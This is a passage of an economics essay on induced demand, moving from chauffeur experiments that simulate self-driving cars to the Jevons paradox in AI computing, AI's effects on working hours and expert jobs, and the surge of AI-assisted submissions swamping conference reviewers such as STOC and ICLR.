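People made hardly any more trips, but they went further and used the car instead of the bus or train. The car carried no passengers for nearly half of the additional distance, mostly because it was on its way to collect someone or going home to avoid a parking fee. In an earlier pilot by Harb and other researchers, with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, driving in the chauffeured car rose by 82 per cent. It rose by 114 per cent in Sacramento, where part of the rise came from households leaving their other cars at home.

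Retired people increased their vehicle kilometres travelled (VKT) by 121 per cent, and families with children by only 18 per cent. VKT rose by 700 per cent in one household that included an elderly person and someone whose disability prevented them from driving. The disabled person's commute fell from an hour by public transport to half an hour. VKT does not distinguish between that trip and one made by an empty car to avoid a parking fee.

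The 60 per cent figure could be too high or too low. The researchers invited 862 households, and two thirds of the participants said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. A third admitted moving some activities into the chauffeur week. The increase drops to 47 per cent without trips longer than 25 miles, some of which people may have saved for that week. But 70 per cent said they would have used a real self-driving car more. One woman, for example, cancelled a late-night trip because she wanted her chauffeur early the next morning.

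In *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use*, Taiebat, Stolper and Xu (2019) used a survey of about 115,000 American households to estimate that a one per cent fall in the combined cost of fuel and time raises vehicle kilometres travelled by 0.39 per cent. Travel responds more to the cost of time, with an elasticity of about 0.4, than to the cost of fuel, with an elasticity of about 0.1. From these elasticities, they forecast that self-driving cars would increase an average household's travel by between 2 and 47 per cent, depending on how far these costs fall.

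At an elasticity of 0.39, the combined cost would have to fall by about 70 per cent to produce the Sacramento result, or by about half to produce the 33 per cent increase without empty trips. The forecast may be too low for households like these, because nobody in the survey owned a car that could make empty trips. Its evidence about time is also weaker than its evidence about fuel, because Taiebat and colleagues inferred the value of each household's time from its income, and well-paid people differ from others in other ways too.

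The estimate also shows how energy use can rise even though e is well below one. At that elasticity, better fuel economy alone would save fuel. But a self-driving car also lowers the cost of time spent in the car, so people travel more and use more fuel. Taiebat and colleagues calculate that a 38 per cent fall in the cost of time would cancel the energy saved by a 20 per cent improvement in fuel economy.

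Robotaxis may have a different effect, because passengers pay for each ride. Someone who owns a self-driving car has already bought it, so they consider only fuel, tolls and parking when deciding whether to send it somewhere. A robotaxi fare also has to cover part of the cost of the vehicle and of driving it empty between customers. The chauffeur experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much robotaxis will add to traffic.

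A million households could slow a city's traffic by driving more, which 43 households could not. Suppose everyone wanted to drive 60 per cent more at any given cost. On a busy road where each one per cent of extra traffic adds 2 per cent to the cost of a trip, congestion would limit the growth in traffic to about 10 per cent if the elasticity e were 2, or about 30 per cent if it were 0.39.

Congestion would probably discourage trips in self-driving cars less than it discourages ordinary driving, because a sleeping passenger minds a jam less than a driver does, and an empty car has nobody inside to be delayed, though it still delays the people behind it. Harb and colleagues suggest that governments discourage empty trips before self-driving cars become common. A congestion charge that also applied to empty cars would do this by giving their owners a reason to keep them out of the queue.

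## Does cheaper AI lead to more computing and more work?

Self-driving cars make travel less tiring. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make writing, programming and research quicker, so they could induce demand for many activities at once. People might use more computing, work longer hours or hire more experts. They might also send more documents to readers who have no more time to read them.

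### The Jevons argument after DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading chatbot for a fraction of what its American competitors had spent. When the news broke in January 2025, the share prices of American technology companies plummeted, according to Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025). Investors presumably feared that companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them.

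Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI use would soar as AI became more efficient. Microsoft sells computing, so Nadella had an interest in that prediction coming true. Fortune (2025) reports that analysts at Bank of America made a similar argument to investors.

The Jevons paradox occurs only if total computing rises along with use. As with fuel, this happens only if *e*, the response of use to cost, is greater than one.

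AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. Suppose the whole fall came from needing less computing per token, and e stayed constant:

| Response of use to price (e) | Growth in use | Computing used, compared with before |
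|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 3% |
| 0.9 | 500-fold | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 100% |
| 1.1 | 2,000-fold | 200% |
| 1.5 | 32,000-fold | 3,200% |

A 500-fold rise in use would look like a spectacular success for Nadella's prediction, yet the total amount of computing would have halved.

### What is the elasticity?

Demirer and colleagues took their data mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so researchers can see how each host's sales change when its price changes relative to the others', while the model's quality stays the same. A 1 per cent lower price was associated with about 1.1 per cent more use, and the standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 per cent.

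The figure is probably too high for the market as a whole. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model, much as a widened road takes drivers from the street beside it. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run, because firms may take time to decide what to use AI for.

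*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, found a much weaker relation. Across models, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This comparison probably errs in the other direction and understates the effect of price, because better models cost more and also attract more users. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of the response to price rose from 0.55 to 1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model.

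So there is no good estimate of how much total use grows over several years when AI in general gets cheaper, which is the number that would settle the argument.

### Cheaper tokens and better models

The growth in use can't settle the question either, because the product keeps changing. According to Demirer and colleagues, the average price developers paid on OpenRouter hardly fell in 2025, staying near $1 per million tokens sent to a model and between $2 and $4 per million tokens of reply. Over the same year, the model behind the median token improved steadily, from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index of AI tests. Developers seem to have used much of the improvement to get better answers instead of smaller bills, just as Mexican households may have used theirs to get larger refrigerators.

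Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split in prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and about every 1.6 years for the middle class, but showed no clear trend for the best models. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

A better model gives people new reasons to use AI at any given price, which shifts the demand curve in the road model. The curve also shifts as more people learn what AI can do. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that firms' spending on this kind of access rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. The Jevons paradox could produce such a rise, but so could better models with no gain in efficiency, and Jevons's example of Scottish iron leaves the same uncertainty about the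 cause.

The two causes also overlap. If more efficient computing lets a company offer a much larger model at last year's price, and customers rush to use it, efficiency has increased total computing by improving the product. This is probably the most plausible version of Nadella's claim, and the hardest to test. Comparing what two hosts charge for the same model can't detect this effect.

Much of the use of a new AI model replaces use of existing ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Most releases left no visible jump in OpenRouter's total. An exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model from xAI, which gained users without an immediate loss to other models. Counting only a new model's tokens would therefore exaggerate its effect on total use, just as counting cars only on a new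 road exaggerates the road's effect on total traffic.

Two conditions of the road case clearly hold for computing, since use has become cheaper for a given quality and there is latent demand. The other two, that users slow one another and that use is unpriced, hold only weakly. Customers can slow one another when a host's machines are full, but Demirer and colleagues found at most a faint sign of this, and a host can buy more machines with the money it earns. Most business customers also pay for each token, so price limits their use. Someone on a free or flat-rate plan is more like a driver on an untolled road. On the whole, though, AI computing is more like coal in Jevons's account than like a motorway.

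### Does efficiency save electricity?

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), the AI researchers Luccioni and Strubell and the scholar Kate Crawford apply the distinction between direct, indirect and economy-wide rebounds to AI's environmental effects. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), which summarises their work, an indirect rebound can come from the time AI saves people as well as the money. AI can also raise resource use across the economy by making harmful activities cheaper and more productive. Competition between AI companies strengthens these effects. The proposed remedy is regulation that turns efficiency gains into actual reductions.

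This shows where savings could go, but not how much of them people lose. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), which compares the energy, water and carbon that models use per query, says that total use is growing far faster than efficiency is improving, in line with the Jevons paradox. If so, AI's electricity use is rising, but the cause could be better models and new customers rather than greater efficiency.

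*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) is more careful and names elastic demand for computing as a condition. It also warns that physical limits are making further gains in hardware efficiency harder and more expensive. If efficiency stopped improving, every increase in use would add fully to electricity demand, even without the paradox.

Falling prices are a poor measure of efficiency. According to Du, competition began doing more than technology to push prices down after May 2024. When a company cuts its price by accepting a smaller profit, each query still uses as much electricity as before. If the price halves in this way and the number of queries rises by 30 per cent, so does electricity use.

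### Hours and workload

If AI halves the time a report takes, an employee could go home early or write two reports. Some studies suggest that people work more when they use AI and others suggest that they don't, but the two groups of studies mostly measure different things.

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed the staff of a 200-person American technology company for eight months and held more than 40 interviews. In an interview with Counts, Ye describes how AI intensified work there. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent requests to AI systems during lunch and in the evening, and they worked on one job while AI worked on another. They often did these things without being asked. Ye thinks that this can feel exciting at first, and that managers then come to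 expect the extra output.

The tasks that nobody would otherwise have attempted look like induced demand. Taking over tasks from colleagues may have added to one person's work while reducing another's, as when a housewife took over the washing from a laundress. The study has no comparison group and covers one firm in an industry where enthusiasm for AI is unusually high, so it is better evidence of how work can expand than of how often this happens.

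Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, covering about 124,000 people outside the technology industry. They ranked occupations by how closely their tasks resemble the contents of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, weekly working hours in an occupation three quarters of the way up this ranking rose by 3.75 relative to hours in an occupation a quarter of the way up.

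That is nearly a tenth of a 40-hour week, and it is hard to believe that AI caused all of it in about a year. The diaries don't record who used AI. Two years after ChatGPT's release, only 28 per cent of workers in suitable occupations used a chatbot daily, even in Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them. If a similar share of American workers had accounted for the whole increase, each would have had to work about 13 more hours a week. Other changes after the pandemic may have affected the same office occupations.

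Jiang and colleagues also propose that AI lengthens the workday by making employees easier to monitor. In 2020, when many people began to work from home, hours rose more in occupations that were more exposed to AI monitoring. If monitoring does lengthen hours, that effect isn't induced demand, because it doesn't depend on any task becoming quicker.

The Danish figures come from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI should affect early, such as accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Between ChatGPT's arrival and December 2024, chatbot users' hours changed no differently from those of similar people who didn't use chatbots. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of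 more than 2 per cent, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. Daily users showed no effect either.

This is the best evidence on paid hours, because it compares users with non-users and doesn't rely on their memory. But official records don't capture a request typed at lunch or an unpaid hour of work in the evening. Most users also said their work had changed, and 85 per cent of those who saved time reported spending it on other tasks. People could be doing more work in the same hours, which would make the Danish records compatible with what Ye saw.

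Workers in Korea seem to have kept much of the time that AI saved them. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in the early summer of 2025. Those who had used AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that people took most of the saving as leisure during the working day. Their measure of working time excludes breaks, so an employee could save 90 minutes a week and still leave the office at the usual hour.

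Extra laundry counted as induced demand, unlike the extra work in Parkinson's law, because people got more of the result. By that test, the Korean survey shows little induced demand so far. But the survey relies on workers' own estimates of their output, and most people would find it hard to say whether they now produce 100 or 110 per cent of what they used to.

Figures from firms that sell software for tracking employees are more dramatic. Fortune (2026) reports that one of these firms, ActivTrak, compared 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they began using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104 per cent, time on chat rose by 145 per cent, and every category of work rose by at least 27 per cent. At that rate, an eight-hour day would have grown to more than ten hours. Yet ActivTrak (2026) also says that the average workday among 163,638 employees got 2 per cent shorter, although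 80 per cent of employees now use AI. People may start using AI when they take on a bigger job, or the software may have begun to record more of what they do.

A randomised trial gives a very different result for email. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) analysed an experiment by Microsoft and 56 firms with more than 6,000 workers, some of whom were given an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Those workers spent less time on email but replied to as many conversations. They did not spend less time in meetings. The researchers suggest that automatic summaries made meetings more useful, so people moved more work into them. If they are right, this is a small example of induced demand.

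Newer surveys are also mixed. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* describes a poll commissioned by another tracking company. In it, 46 per cent of AI users said their employers expected them to handle more, but only 26 per cent put saved time into extra tasks.

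Whether workload grows the way traffic does on a widened road depends a good deal on who pays for another task. A client who pays by the hour has a reason not to ask for a fifth draft, but a manager with salaried staff can ask for one without paying more, and the employee gives up an evening to write it. In that kind of job, all four conditions can hold: drafts are quicker, people want more of them, each request delays the others, and nobody is charged for the delay. Employees who can quietly keep the time they save, as many in Korea apparently did, are better protected than drivers on a widened road.

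### Radiologists and the demand for experts

The hopeful argument about jobs applies Bessen's account of cotton to expert services. If AI makes a lawyer's or doctor's services cheaper, people may buy so much more of them that the profession grows.

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the usual example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Nearly a decade later, American hospitals were still training them and struggling to hire enough. Ageing populations need more scans anyway, and AI may have taken over little of the job, since radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. This could explain the shortage just as well as the view, held by some people, that cheaper scan-reading creates more work for radiologists.

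The elasticity needed to protect an expert's job can be high, because the expert's time is only part of what a service costs. Suppose reading a scan makes up a quarter of its cost, and the machine, the building and other staff make up the rest. If AI halves the reading time, the scan becomes only 12.5 per cent cheaper. The number of scans would have to double to keep radiologists equally busy, which requires an elasticity of about 5.2. With an elasticity of one, the number of scans would rise by 14 per cent and the hours spent reading them would fall by 43 per cent.

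The outlook is better where patients wait for scans instead of paying for them. If radiologists are the bottleneck, doctors may hold back requests because the queue is long. Faster reading then lets more patients through straight away, and radiologists stay fully occupied for as long as the queue lasts. The held-back requests are latent demand, like the trips people don't make because a road is congested, and meeting them benefits both patients and radiologists.

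Critics of the hopeful argument reply that AI may do the added work as well. If AI reads nine scans in ten without help, the number of scans must grow tenfold for radiologists to have as many to read as before. Unlike an additional car, which always takes up road space, an additional scan may take none of a radiologist's time. Cheaper scans could then increase demand for computing and machines but add little work for people.

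AI can also change the work people do alongside it. In Denmark, about 8 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, and the share was about 17 per cent where employers promoted its use. These tasks partly replace the work that AI removes, but they will last only as long as people can check AI's work better or more cheaply than another AI system can.

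Evidence so far shows little effect on employment from firms' own use of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a sharp fall since 2022 in the number of young Americans working in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in others. Those workplaces did not hire fewer people, lay off more or change the mix of ages they employed.

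That is a good reason to doubt that employers replaced their junior staff with chatbots in those two years, but it doesn't rule out that AI eliminated some junior jobs. Suppose a shop owner starts writing advertisements with a chatbot instead of paying an agency. The agency lays off a junior copywriter even if it has never adopted AI, and a comparison of agencies with and without AI would miss the loss. Bank tellers lost work in a similar way when customers began to bank by phone. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then.

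Forecasts vary widely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Records from the first two years don't show which forecast is right, but they suggest that people's tasks change before their pay or hours do.

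### Crowded reviewers

The closest parallel to a road is work where AI makes documents easy to produce but a person still has to read them. Academic conferences are a good place to look for this effect because they count their submissions.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. STOC's public list shows 1,665 for 2027. The organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. They say AI has made it much easier to write papers that make progress on important problems, even for authors who don't understand the problems.

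Nobody has counted how many of the additional 865 papers exist because of AI. Submissions were level over the previous two years, so ordinary growth is an unlikely explanation. Submissions to two other conferences in the field, SODA and ITCS, also rose, by 50 and 66 per cent. Authors therefore can't simply have moved papers from one conference to another, just as drivers can't simply have changed route if traffic also rises on the parallel roads.

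Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, grew even faster. The STOC organisers report 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. This is a less clear case than STOC because machine learning was also booming, but submissions tripled from 2026 to 2027, growing far faster than they had the year before.

STOC's programme committee has 99 members. If three of them had to read each paper, each member would have read about 24 papers at the old volume and would read about 50 now. Outside reviewers share the load, but their number is limited too.

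All four conditions of the road case hold here. Writing a paper takes less effort, many people want a publication at a famous conference, every submission takes reviewers' attention from the others, and authors don't pay for the reviewers' time. The crowding is worse than in the road case because AI has done more to speed up writing than reviewing.

Authors also barely feel the congestion they cause. Drivers have to wait in the queues they join, which keeps some people at home. In the model of a busy road, with b and e both at 2, doubling the number of trips people want to make at a given cost raises traffic by only 15 per cent, because the worsening queue deters the rest. An author can do other things after submitting a paper, like the owner of an empty self-driving car. A lower chance of acceptance might even lead some authors to submit more papers.

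The new rules are meant to restore some of the deterrent. No author may appear on more than five submissions, and the organisers post every submission publicly under its authors' names. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The video works somewhat like a toll, but it takes authors' time instead of their money. An author who understands the proof can record the video in an afternoon, while one who doesn't may have to spend weeks learning the proof. A fee would deter a poor student with a good proof more than a rich author with a bad one. The limit of five is cruder, because it stops one person from flooding the conference but doesn't stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one paper each.

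Submissions doubled despite the rules, and might have risen further without them. Authors had until two weeks after the submission deadline to upload their videos, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn, so the committee may have had fewer than 1,665 papers to judge.

Reviewers may also use language models, which should help them review more papers. But the organisers still expect people to make the judgements, and a five-day conference has time for a limited number of talks. Recruiters and courts could face the same problem, because applications and legal claims are also easier to write than they used to be but still take someone's time to read. An employer can ignore most applications, but a court usually has to deal with every claim.
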